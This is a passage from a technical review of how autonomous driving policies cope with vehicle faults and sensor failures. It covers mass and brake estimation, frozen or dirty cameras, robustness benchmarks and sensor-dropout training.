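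$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(c = 1) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\theta'}(c = \theta'/\theta),$$

where $\omega$ sets how much the imagined altered car counts. The policy trains to maximise reward on both.

Even without this extra training, the method was stable across the range of masses, partly because its policy outputs a target state and a feedback controller sets the pedals and steering. But it did worse when steering was reduced. Training in imagined cars with restricted steering raised the reward considerably when steering was limited to half the normal angle, and barely affected driving in the original car.

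This is the most direct evidence that a driving policy should change its plan when the vehicle loses capability. But the study did not test weakened brakes or a deflated tyre, and its vehicle model ignores tyre slip, so the model is suitable only for fairly gentle cornering. The method's basic driving was also far from roadworthy. It succeeded in 77% of simulated drives built from recorded Pittsburgh traffic, compared with 93% for a simple rule-based driver that received exact positions.

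Li and colleagues also supplied the correct parameters in their main tests. In an appendix, they started with wrong values, drove ten episodes, updated the values from the data and repeated the cycle. The errors shrank and the rewards tended to rise. Updating every ten episodes would suit a car that carries a new load all day, but would be too slow for one whose tyre has just burst.

### What the networks are told in training

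Work on other robots shows more clearly what a policy needs to know about a fault, and when. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez simulated a floating platform that has to reach a point and hold its position while up to four of its eight thrusters are weak, dead or stuck on. They trained an actor, which chooses the actions, alongside a critic. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so the critic can receive the true fault $\theta$ during training without the robot having to supply it later.

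This helps because training reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}, \theta) - V(o_t, \theta).$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction. Without $\theta$, the critic predicts an average result, so even a good action on a badly damaged robot looks like a mistake. Giving the critic $\theta$ lets it predict what is normal for a robot in that condition, and the result is judged against that prediction.

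| Actor | Faults in training? | Critic receives the fault? | Success with four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | No | 4.8% |
| Memory | Yes | No | At most 4.0% |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | 66.4% |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | 70.2% |
| Memory, and receives the fault itself | Yes | Not specified | 82.4% |

The actor without memory succeeds in 66.4% of episodes, even though it cannot identify a fault from past motion. Most of the improvement must therefore come from a general way of moving that tolerates faults and corrects errors as they appear. This is possible because a platform with eight thrusters has some redundancy. The result may not carry over to a car with half its braking force, because the car has no spare brakes and its safe speed depends on how much force remains.

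The 4.0% result looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what memory can infer, so it doesn't prove that memory is useless either. Those policies were trained with faults and still did no better than one that had never encountered any, and their scores varied by more than 13 points between training runs even with a single fault.

Telling the actor about the fault helped most when thrusters failed completely. With four dead thrusters, the actor that was given the fault as input succeeded in 80.1% of episodes, and the one with memory succeeded in 52.2%. With four weakened thrusters, the success rates were 98.8% and 96.2%.

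Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) took the opposite approach in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, giving the policy an explicit estimate of each joint's health. In their simulations of walking robots and a robot arm, health is a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the joint's command, and a network estimates it from the last ten steps. On flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie scored 52.1 with the estimate and 16.9 after training on the same faults without it. A policy that had never trained on faults scored 14.9, so training on faults alone helped little. However, the policy trained on faults without the estimate also lacked the ten-step history, so some of the benefit may come from the history.

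These results seem to conflict with RMA, where explicit estimates did badly. The difference may be that each health value affects one joint in a simple way, while changes in several of RMA's 17 numbers can produce similar motion. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also found that requiring a readable estimate lowered success by 11 points compared with their best policy, but by only about 5 compared with the same architecture without that requirement. A readable estimate may be worth that loss in a car, since a planner can turn an estimate of braking force directly into a speed limit.

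### Extra load or an uphill road

Whether any of these methods can work depends on identifiability, meaning whether the available data are enough to separate one explanation from another. Mass is a good example because engineers have studied it for decades. On a level road, and ignoring air and rolling resistance, the driving force $F$ and acceleration $a$ satisfy $F_k = m a_k + e_k$ at each sample $k$, where $e_k$ is an error. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the least-squares estimate of mass has a standard error of

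$$\sigma_m = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_e$ is 300 N and the car takes ten samples a second. Estimating the mass to within 50 kg then takes about 3.6 seconds of acceleration at 1 m/s², or 90 seconds at 0.2 m/s². Driving at constant speed gives no information about the mass. Real errors are not independent, so the estimate would take longer in practice.

An unknown slope makes the problem harder. If a force of 1,500 N accelerates a car at 0.75 m/s² instead of the expected 1 m/s², the car may weigh 2,000 kg instead of 1,500 kg, or it may be on a 2.5% uphill slope. Changing the force would distinguish the two explanations. At 3,000 N, a 2,000 kg car on flat ground would accelerate at 1.5 m/s², and a 1,500 kg car on the slope would accelerate at 1.75 m/s².

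Control engineers call this requirement excitation. Write the acceleration as $a = \phi^\top \beta$, with $\phi = (F, -g)$ for the known quantities and $\beta = (1/m, \sin\gamma)$ for the unknown ones. *Correct Online Estimation of the Powertrain Time Constants in Adaptive Vehicular Platooning* (2026) distinguishes finite excitation, which has to hold over one time interval, from persistent excitation, which has to keep recurring. In its usual form, the condition over an interval is

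$$\int_{t_s}^{t_e} \phi\,\phi^\top\, dt \succeq \alpha I \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0.$$

In words, the inputs must vary enough to reveal every unknown. A constant force fails this test.

Tests on real trucks support this. In *Recursive Least Squares with Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng estimated a truck's mass to within 5% when its inputs varied enough, but they note that an estimator cannot separate mass from slope under constant acceleration in a fixed gear. Their estimator discounts old data at a different rate for each unknown, because slope changes continually and mass does not. In simulation, using a single rate for both caused very large errors in the estimated mass when the slope changed continuously. In *Online Vehicle Mass Estimation Using Recursive Least Squares and Supervisory Data Extraction*, Fathy, Kang and Stein (2008)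 likewise found that missing slope measurements can make estimation much slower. A map with road gradients would help.

Other faults are ambiguous in similar ways. The entries below are engineering judgements.

| What the car measures | Possible causes | What would help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Slow acceleration | Extra load, uphill slope, weak motor, dragging brake | Several levels of throttle; road gradient from a map |
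| Slow braking | Weak brakes, extra load, downhill slope, ice | Motion just before braking; wheel speeds, which reveal slipping |
| Steady pull to one side | Flat tyre, dragging brake, crosswind, sloping road surface | Tyre pressure; whether the pull persists on another road |
| Wide turns | Flat front tyre, ice, restricted steering | Measured wheel angle |

An estimator that allows for only one cause will attribute every change to it. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) includes a partial safeguard. Its controller estimates tyre grip, but a monitor blocks the update when the data do not fit the model. The system then lowers the assumed grip gradually and passes the new value to the planner, so that the plan doesn't suddenly become impossible. In simulation, this completed the task in 24.4% less time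 than a controller that always assumed the worst case. The monitor can detect a mismatch but can't identify a flat tyre as the cause.

### Testing the brakes

A car on a motorway may not brake for many minutes, and during that time no estimator can detect weak brakes from the car's motion. The mass studies offer little help. Vahidi and colleagues, and Wang, Ye and colleagues in *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025), both left out periods of friction braking because they had no reliable way to work out the force the brakes produced.

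The policy can't determine the drive, brake and mass factors from the car's motion alone, because in the acceleration formula from *Beyond Planning*, doubling all three together leaves the motion unchanged on any road. It can still estimate the stopping distance, which depends only on the ratio of brake force to mass, because a single application of the brakes is enough to measure that ratio.

A car could test its brakes by deliberately braking for a moment and measuring how much speed it loses. If full braking normally slows the car at 8 m/s², applying a quarter of full braking for one second would slow a healthy car by 2 m/s and a car with half its braking force by 1 m/s. A 5% downhill slope would make healthy brakes appear to have only 75% of their force, but the car can correct for this by subtracting the acceleration it measured while coasting just before the test.

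The truck study by Wang, Ye and colleagues supports the general idea of driving in a way that reveals a hidden parameter. Two of their four ordinary driving profiles gave poor mass estimates, while profiles designed for estimating mass met the required accuracy on a real Scania truck. The designed profiles could be part of a normal trip, so they would not require a separate calibration run.

A gentle test of the brakes measures how much force the car gets for a given command, not the maximum force, and it could miss brakes that fade when hot. It can also surprise the driver behind, so the best time is probably at low speed soon after the car sets off. In a city, ordinary stops provide the same information without a separate test.

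RMA's training method is unlikely to produce this behaviour by itself. A teacher that is given the state of its brakes gains nothing by testing them, and the estimator learns only from the driving that results. In the earlier example with 50 metres of clear road, 1% of cars can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8. Before any braking, an estimator trained to minimise squared error would output the average, 7.96 m/s². The policy would then drive at 28.2 m/s, almost the same speed as if the brakes were certain to work.

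A policy with memory that learns directly from reward could discover the test. In the same example, if testing lowers the score by 0.1 points, a policy that tests before choosing its speed averages 27.8 points, while one that always drives slowly averages 20. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also cite a theoretical result that copying a fully informed teacher can fail in general, and they suspect that their stuck-on thrusters would require similar active tests.

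### Blowouts and false alarms

Blowouts pose the opposite problem, because the evidence arrives at once but the policy has little time to use it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 6 metres in the first 0.2 seconds after a blowout. At that point, data from before the blowout still fill 60% of a half-second history like RMA's and 96% of a five-second history like that of Rana and colleagues.

The thruster experiments show the same effect. When faults appeared partway through an episode, success fell by 15.2 points for a policy that used a fixed window of 32 observations and by 5.5 points for the policy with recurrent memory. Even the policy that instantly received information about the new fault lost 6.9 points, because it was already moving in a way that suited the healthy robot.

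The first response to a blowout therefore has to come from feedback, such as stability control and steering corrections, which work without a diagnosis. An estimate of what has changed becomes useful a little later, when the policy has to decide how fast to take the next bend.

A detector could respond faster with a lower threshold or a shorter window, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose a fault shifts a residual by 1 m/s², the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the car takes 20 independent samples a second. The detector averages the samples in each window and raises an alarm if their average exceeds 0.5 m/s². With one-second windows, a healthy car triggers about 46 false alarms an hour. With five-second windows, it triggers one in about 4,800 hours, but at 30 m/s the car travels 150 metres before each decision.

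When faults are rare, most alarms from even a good detector can be false. If one trip in 10,000 starts with weak brakes, and a detector catches all of them but also raises a false alarm on one healthy trip in 1,000, about ten alarms in eleven are false. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a gentle test of the brakes, but not if it makes the car stop on a motorway.

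## What do driving policies do when a camera or lidar fails?

A dead camera doesn't affect the brakes or steering, so an estimator that monitors how the car moves cannot detect it. Any evidence of the fault is in the sensor data, and how clear it is depends on how the sensor fails.

### How sensor data goes wrong

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight kinds of camera failure and five kinds of lidar failure. For example, a camera can lose its whole image, or mud can cover part of the lens. A blocked lidar loses one wedge of its scan, and dust adds points where there is no object. *RCP Bench* (2025) includes two others, the continuous loss of images from particular viewpoints and data with mismatched timing.

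The checks in the table are engineering judgements.

| Failure | What the policy receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | A black image, or no lidar points | Brightness, or a count of the points |
| Frozen | The same old image again and again | Timestamps; identical frames while the car is moving |
| Delayed | A correct image of an earlier moment | Timestamps from the moment of capture |
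| Partly blocked | A clear image with one patch missing | A patch that stays still while the scene moves |
| Miscalibrated | A clear image from a slightly wrong angle | Disagreement with another sensor |
| Noisy or blurred | An image that is poor all over | Image statistics, though weather can look similar |

A small miscalibration can cause a large position error. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, which is a quarter of the width of a typical lane.

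A frozen image can be more dangerous than a black one because it is a sharp picture of a road that the car has already driven along. Suppose the camera freezes when a car at 15 m/s is 40 metres from a stationary queue. Suppose also that the policy always brakes just hard enough to stop within the distance $D$ that it infers from the image:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2D}.$$

With a working camera, $D$ shrinks as the car approaches, and the deceleration stays at 2.8 m/s² until the car stops. With the frozen image, $D$ stays at 40 metres, so the policy brakes more and more gently as the car slows. After $x$ metres its speed is

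$$v = v_0\, e^{-x/(2D)},$$

and it hits the queue at 9.1 m/s (33 km/h). A policy that stopped whenever its images went black could avoid this crash. A policy that kept its speed would hit the queue at 54 km/h, so the comparison depends on what the policy does without images.

A constant delay causes a similar but limited error. At 15 m/s, an image that is half a second old makes the queue appear 7.5 metres further away than it is.

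Missing frames can also cause problems after the images return. *ADPerf* (2025) examined a driving system whose tracking software treated an obstacle as gone if it went undetected for over a second. When the obstacle reappeared, the software had no past positions from which to predict its path. The poor predictions made the system replan constantly, and the car got stuck.

### Why a blind policy can score well

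Open-loop testing scores a plan against recorded driving, while closed-loop testing lets the policy's actions determine what happens next. Besides sensor data, most policies receive ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Ego status can be nearly enough to score well in an open-loop test. If the human driver was going straight at a steady speed, a plan to carry on will match the recording whether or not the cameras work.

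*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a planner called VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Replacing every camera image with a blank one reduced the planner's object detection score from 45.5 to zero, but increased the average distance between its planned and recorded positions only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Simulated fog and glare slightly lowered the collision rate.

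Changing the speed reading had a far larger effect. With normal images and half the true speed as input, the average error was 3.19 metres. For this planner, a faulty speed sensor would be worse than the loss of every camera, at least by these scores. A small network that received only ego status and a navigation command, with no images, had an error of 0.35 metres, slightly better than VAD's. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. Blank images did increase the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure they introduced, from 2.47% to 3.71%.

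The network's design may also contribute. Tang, Feng and colleagues blame designs that mix ego status early into the network's representation of the vehicle's surroundings, which lets ego status dominate planning.

Some planners do depend on their images. On nuScenes, *BridgeAD*, the planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), had an average error of 0.59 metres with normal images and 2.76 metres with blank ones. Its collision rate rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front view, the error was 0.68 metres and the collision rate was 0.22%, so the side and rear cameras mattered much less in these recordings. They might matter more in a test with many lane changes.

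A policy that ignores its surroundings does poorly in closed-loop tests. *Bench2Drive* (2024) introduced a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, partly because planners could do so well on nuScenes using ego status alone. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that AD-MLP, a planner that uses no images, scored 18 out of 100 on this benchmark and succeeded on none of the routes, while the camera-based planner UniAD scored 46. AD-MLP also had five times UniAD's error in the benchmark's open-loop test. This means ego status alone does well on nuScenes partly because the driving there is simple, and not just because the test is open-loop.

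### Glare and dirt over the hazard

*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) introduces HIDE, a benchmark of 691 nuScenes scenes from 80 drives in Singapore and Boston. It includes only scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist within 35 metres and close to the path that the human driver took. The median distance to the nearest hazard is 18.8 metres.

The tests covered three vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are driving policies built on pretrained models of images and text. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive take four successive frames from each of three front-facing cameras and plan the next five seconds of driving. Impromptu-VLA takes one front image and plans the next three seconds.

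For each scene, Guo and Song added a patch of glare or lens dirt over the hazard in the front camera's images. They repeated the test with the patch at the same height but on the far side of the image. Both versions damage the image equally, but only the first hides the hazard. For comparison, they also added fog, rain and the overexposure seen at the end of a tunnel, all of which affect the whole image. The test is open-loop, and a plan counts as a collision if it overlaps a hazard's recorded position at the same moment.

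The table gives AutoVLA's results on 688 scenes; its output was incomplete in the other three. The damage affects all four frames in every row except the one for sudden glare.

| Condition | Collision rate | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.1% | – |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% | +4.8 (3.1 to 6.8) |
| Same dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | +0.7 (−0.9 to 2.5) |
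| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% | +3.8 (2.0 to 5.7) |
| Same glare elsewhere | 15.7% | −0.4 (−2.2 to 1.5) |
| Severe glare over the hazard | 20.9% | +4.8 (2.8 to 7.0) |
| Severe glare over the hazard, latest frame only | 16.6% | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.5) |
| Fog | 20.2% | +4.1 (1.9 to 6.2) |
| Rain | 16.6% | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.5) |

The same patch of dirt therefore did almost no harm unless it covered the hazard. AutoVLA did not plan cautiously when dirt hid part of its view. In 39 scenes its plan collided only when dirt covered the hazard, and in 36 of those the plan went further than it did with clean images. The average increase across all 39 scenes was 5.4 metres.

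These figures are not crash rates. Even with clean images, AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of scenes, mostly by running into a stationary car that the human driver had stopped behind. The first contact came at a median of 4.5 seconds, and a real car would replan many times before then. Within the first three seconds, only 0.6% of the clean plans collided, and the dirt added 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

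The cars were also moving slowly, with a median speed of 1.9 m/s. The car was standing still in 247 scenes, which account for about 20 of the 33 net extra collisions caused by dirt covering the hazard. Much of the effect therefore comes from plans to set off towards a hidden car, rather than from failures to brake at speed.

On average, dirt over the hazard made AutoVLA's plans 0.66 metres longer than dirt elsewhere did, and Impromptu-VLA's 0.17 metres longer, but it made Qwen-Drive's 1.12 metres shorter. Qwen-Drive's collision rate barely changed, from 2.4% to 3.0%. Impromptu-VLA had no collisions in its 134 scenes, so its result shows that its plans changed but not that it became less safe.

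However, Qwen-Drive's caution was unreliable. Fog made its plans slightly longer and raised its collision rate by 8.7 points, the largest increase for any model in the daytime tests. Moderate glare away from the hazard raised the rate by 2.8 points, although damage away from the hazard generally had little effect. In real night-time recordings, Qwen-Drive again shortened its plans when dirt covered the hazard, by 0.51 metres, but its collision rate was 9.0 points higher than with dirt elsewhere. Slowing down slightly was not enough when the policy still planned to drive through the hidden object.

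### Repairing the image with an older one

Severe glare did little harm when it affected only the latest frame, presumably because the three earlier frames still showed the hazard. Guo and Song used this result to design a repair that needs no retraining:

1. The software stores the last clean frame $R$ from each camera.
2. It divides the new frame $F$ into small blocks and compares them with $R$. It flags blocks that have become overexposed or have lost more than 65% of their texture, and ignores areas such as sky that had little texture before.
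3. It combines the flagged blocks into a mask $M$ and calculates the share $a$ of the image that they cover.
4. It fills a small damaged area from the older frame, or replaces the whole image if the damage is extensive.

In symbols, the policy receives

$$\hat F = \begin{cases} F & a = 0,\\ F \odot (1-M) + R' \odot M & 0 < a \le 0.25,\\ R & a > 0.25, \end{cases}$$

where $R'$ is the older frame after the software has warped it to match the current view, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

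On 600 scenes, the repair lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% with dirt over the hazard, and from 20.2% to 17.2% in fog. Methods that enhanced or filled in the current image did not significantly reduce the collisions caused by dirt, because the covered area contains no trace of the hazard, which is visible in an older frame.

Guo and Song then developed a second version that skips the warping, which had distorted nearby objects, and handles fog separately. On new scenes with dirt over the hazard, it lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5%, compared with 24.2% for the best of four learned repair methods. In daylight, the first version made Qwen-Drive's plans less cautious. With dirt over the hazard, the plans became about a metre longer and the collision rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, although that increase was not significant.

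The repair deliberately shows the policy an old image, as the frozen camera did, but here the car travels less far before the image is replaced. In these tests the older frame was two seconds old, and a car moving at 1.9 m/s covers 3.8 metres in that time. At 25 m/s it covers 50 metres. If the planner can tolerate a 5-metre error in the car's position, the old frame is usable for 2.6 seconds at the lower speed but only 0.2 seconds at the higher one.

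An image repaired with an old frame will not show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera captured that frame, and it shows no sign of damage. Dirt can stay on a lens for hours, far longer than any stored frame remains useful. A safe version of this repair would need an age limit for frames that depends on speed, and a different response once the frame is too old.

False detections could make the stored frame older than intended. The published procedure updates it only when the detector flags nothing, but the detector flagged more than 2% of the image in 60% of clean frames. Guo and Song also tested a simpler repair that replaced the whole image whenever the detector flagged any part of it. On clean images from the new scenes, Qwen-Drive's collision rate was 6.2% with this simpler repair, 5.2% with no repair and 4.3% with their second version. Using old images unnecessarily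 may therefore do some harm even in slow traffic.

### Damage to the whole image

Most earlier benchmarks degrade the entire image. RoboBEV, which Guo and Song describe, simulates sensor failures, motion, lighting and weather to test networks that build a top-down view of the surroundings from camera images. Those networks do not plan, and VAD's results show that a planning score can change little even when perception collapses.

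Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, applied whole-image damage to driving policies. Their main test used NAVSIM, which has 12,146 test scenes from recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates the policy's four-second plan, but other road users follow their recorded paths and the policy does not replan, so the test is closer to open-loop than to closed-loop. Each plan receives a score of

$$100 \cdot \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

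NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. The other terms in the score are progress, time to collision and comfort. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero. A one-point fall across the whole test set could mean that about 121 plans went from a perfect score to zero, or that thousands became slightly worse.

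AutoVLA's score fell the most, from 89.5 on clean images to 84.2 with blur and 80.4 at half brightness. The version of Qwen-Drive trained with reinforcement learning fell from 90.5 to 88.2 with blur and 89.9 at half brightness. A model's score on clean images did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. Among 11 models, snow reversed the ranking of 17 of the 55 possible pairs.

A small loss can mean that a policy makes little use of its camera images, rather than that it copes well with damage to them. One version of a model called NoRD lost an average of only 0.3 points to motion blur, image compression and noise, but it scored just 76.6 on clean images. Fu and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey to measure how much models depend on their cameras, and found that weak use of the images partly explained NoRD's small losses. Reinforcement learning increased dependence on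 the images in all seven pairs of models, and the models that came to depend more on their images also tended to lose more when those images were damaged.

Depending more on cameras does not necessarily make a policy fragile, though. Fu and colleagues trained their model, DriveBase+, on blurred and darkened images as well as clean ones. It depended more on its images than a comparison model did, yet it scored 91.3 on clean images and averaged 90.8 across five kinds of image damage. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the same kind of training reduced the average drop in score under blur and darkness from 2.20 to 0.38 points. For kinds of damage not included in training, nearly all of the benefit came on motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training.

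Ego status can also help. Removing it from one model lowered the clean score by 0.6 points and increased the loss from blur by another 0.6. When the images are poor, an accurate speed reading helps predict where the car will be next. Ego status becomes a problem when the policy relies on it instead of detecting obstacles.

### Explanations as a warning sign

Some VLA models write a short explanation for each plan, which might reveal that the model has missed something. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model, in an open-loop study of 1,996 recorded scenarios. The study degraded the images from every camera with noise at four levels, fog at two levels, darkness or excess brightness.

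The average error over the 6.4-second plan was 2.00 metres on clean images, 2.09 in heavy fog and 2.30 with the strongest noise. Individual plans changed more than the average error did, because some of the altered plans ended up closer to the recorded path. With the strongest noise, 70.6% of plans differed from the clean plan by more than 5 metres. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 waypoints, so 5 metres corresponds to roughly 0.6 metres at a typical waypoint.

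The plan differed by 21.8 metres on the same scale (about 2.7 metres per waypoint) when the damage changed the explanation, and by 4.1 metres (about 0.5 metres per waypoint) when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose monitoring explanations to detect unreliable plans while the vehicle is driving.

The measure compares the explanation for a damaged image with the one for a clean copy of the same image, but a car with a failing camera has no clean copy. A real monitor would have to compare successive frames or different cameras, and explanations also change when the traffic does. The measure also counts any change of wording. Darkness changed 39% of the explanations but added only 0.05 metres to the average error. The idea is promising as a warning sign, but the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise on the road.

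### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, an error changes what the policy observes next, so small mistakes can build up. Bench2Drive-Robust, a 2026 benchmark that Guo and Song cite, tests closed-loop driving under camera stream failures, ego status errors and control delays. These faults are closer to component failures than blur or snow are. Testing ego status errors matters because VAD reacted strongly to a wrong speed.

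*SWIFT* (2026) tested the effect of delay in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. The simulated car kept following its previous commands until the new ones took effect. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the driving policy scored 75.6 out of 100 and succeeded on 52% of its runs. Its score fell to 50.2 with a delay of half a second and to 11.3 with a delay of one second, when fewer than 1% of runs succeeded. The test delayed the commands rather than the images, but either delay makes the car act on an old view of the road. A policy that knew the length of the delay could correct for the car's own movement, but not for a sudden change by another driver.

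Tao and colleagues tested camera and lidar faults on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, with each fault lasting the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points.

| Policy | Camera faulty | Lidar faulty | Both faulty |
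|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the faulty sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Combines both with equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, which learns how to combine them | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Tao and colleagues' policy, which gives less weight to unreliable data | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With a faulty camera and a perfect lidar, the policy that weighted both sensors equally scored no better than a policy that had only the faulty camera. The camera data evidently harmed the plan as much as the lidar data helped it. Redundant sensors are therefore not enough if the policy cannot identify which one is reliable.

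Lidar also cannot replace everything a camera provides. The policy that used only lidar often ran red lights because lidar does not measure their colour. After a total camera failure, even a policy with perfect lidar would need to get the state of traffic lights from another source or avoid junctions that have them.

When a camera or lidar failed, the cars mostly kept driving. With both sensors faulty, TransFuser still completed 77% of each route on average, but infractions cut its score to 24.5. The comparison ranks the policies under faults but lacks their scores with working sensors, so it doesn't show how much the faults lowered each policy's score.

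*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports closed-loop tests in which a driving model completed all three runs in normal conditions but failed 11 of 12 runs with mud, sun glare, raindrops or wet ground. In the failed runs, it collided, oversteered or left the road. A fine-tuned version completed all 12. Three runs per condition are too few to rank the conditions, but the difference between the two versions is large.

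### Comparing the tests

The studies differ in what they damage as well as in how they score the result.

| Study | Type of test | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Open-loop, recorded drives | All camera images, or the speed reading |
| Guo and Song | Open-loop, recorded drives | Part of the front image, or all images |
| Fu and colleagues | Simulated plans in recorded traffic, without reactions | Every image that the policy reads |
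| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | Open-loop, recorded drives | All camera images |
| *SWIFT* | Closed-loop, simulation | Timing of the commands |
| Tao and colleagues | Closed-loop, simulation | Part or all of the camera image, the lidar scan or both |

The studies broadly agree that driving policies do not reliably slow down when information is missing. AutoVLA drove further when dirt hid the hazard, Qwen-Drive slowed for dirt but not for fog, and TransFuser kept driving with two faulty sensors. A likely reason is that policies learn from drivers and simulated experts who had a clear view. Those demonstrations contain few examples of slowing down because part of the view has disappeared.

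*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) points out that the usual error and collision measures leave out cases in which a model fails to produce a valid plan. A model that breaks down completely on its hardest images could then appear to improve. *RoboDriveVLM* counts these failures in its scores. Leaving them out matters little in HIDE, which lost only three scenes this way.

Damaging the whole image is a reasonable way to test for fog or a badly exposed camera, but it can give misleading results for dirt, glare and local blockages. It both lowers image quality and hides the hazard, so either could have caused a drop in the score. Placing the damage at random doesn't solve this. If the dirt in HIDE had covered the hazard in 30% of scenes and landed elsewhere in the rest, AutoVLA's collision rate would have risen by only about 1.9 points. An engineer might accept that average, even though the increase is 4.8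 points when the dirt covers the hazard.

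## How can a policy be trained to drive with missing sensors?

A policy that has trained only with working sensors has no practice at driving without one. Sensor dropout provides that practice by hiding some sensor inputs at random during training. For a policy that imitates an expert, a training step works like this:

1. The training program takes a recorded moment, with readings $o$ from $M$ sensors and the expert's action $a^*$.
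2. It draws a random mask $m$ with one entry per sensor: 1 to keep the reading, 0 to hide it.
3. It gives the policy the remaining readings, ideally together with the mask.
4. It compares the policy's output with $a^*$ and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

Over many steps, this looks for

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a^*),\ m\sim q}\Big[\ell\big(\pi(m\odot o,\ m),\ a^*\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference and $q$ is the distribution from which the program draws masks. In reinforcement learning, a simulator and a reward take the place of the recording and the expert.

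*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced sensor dropout for a simulated race car that learned by trial and error. The car had a front camera, a laser scanner and ten physical measurements, such as its speed. Without dropout, the policy's performance collapsed when it lost the camera, which supplied 88% of the features in its combined input. With dropout, the car could still drive when it lost both the camera and the laser. It still had the physical measurements, which included its position and angle on the track, and there were no other cars to avoid.

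A sensor can fail in the middle of a bend, so the policy's commands should not jump when the mask changes. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the actions the policy chooses with different sets of sensors. With one of their two training algorithms, dropout reduced the variance of the acceleration command across these sets from 0.57 to 0.04, and the penalty reduced it to 0.01. The penalty is sensible on an empty track, but in traffic a policy that has just lost its front camera should sometimes act differently than it would with the camera working.

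The choice of $q$ also determines how often the policy trains with every sensor working. Three inputs have seven combinations with at least one input left, and the race car's training initially gave each the same probability, so the full set came up in one step in seven. A car with six cameras has 63 such combinations, so with equal probabilities the full set would come up in under 2% of steps. It probably makes more sense to give most of the weight to the full set and to likely failures, such as the loss of one camera or of several that share a power supply.

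### Telling the policy what is missing

Training software often replaces a hidden reading with zero, but zero can also be a real measurement. A speed of zero can mean that the car is stopped or that the speed sensor has failed. The mask removes this ambiguity by adding one number per sensor.

Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, tested masked training on walking robots and robot arms, not road cars. The training program picks a random group of sensors, never all of them, and drops each sensor in it with a fixed probability. For small inputs such as joint sensors, the policy receives the mask alongside the readings. For cameras, the network leaves out the missing image.

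In the walking-robot experiments, one sensor failed at a time. On a simulated two-legged walker with seven sensors, an ordinary policy earned a total reward of 900 to 950 when all seven worked. When a failed sensor's reading was replaced with zero, the most harmful failure left a reward 5 to 20 times lower than the least harmful one. Masked training kept the average reward high across the walker's tasks. On Cassie, a more complex two-legged robot, replacing readings with zero left no usable policy.

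Skand and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict the missing reading from the previous ten states. This worked better than filling in zeros but worse than masked training. They suggest that prediction errors lead the robot into unfamiliar states, where the predictions get worse.

These tests assume that something else has already detected the failure, which may not be true in a car. A frozen or dirty camera still delivers images, so its mask entry might stay at 1. Engineers could prepare a policy for this by changing the entry late, or leaving it wrong, in some training steps.

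### Which sensors to hide

Hiding inputs at random during training can do more harm than good. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper, in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. The robot's policy used camera images, motor currents and a language instruction. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials when every input worked, but in 2 of 30 when all the images were missing from a random 10% of its planning steps.

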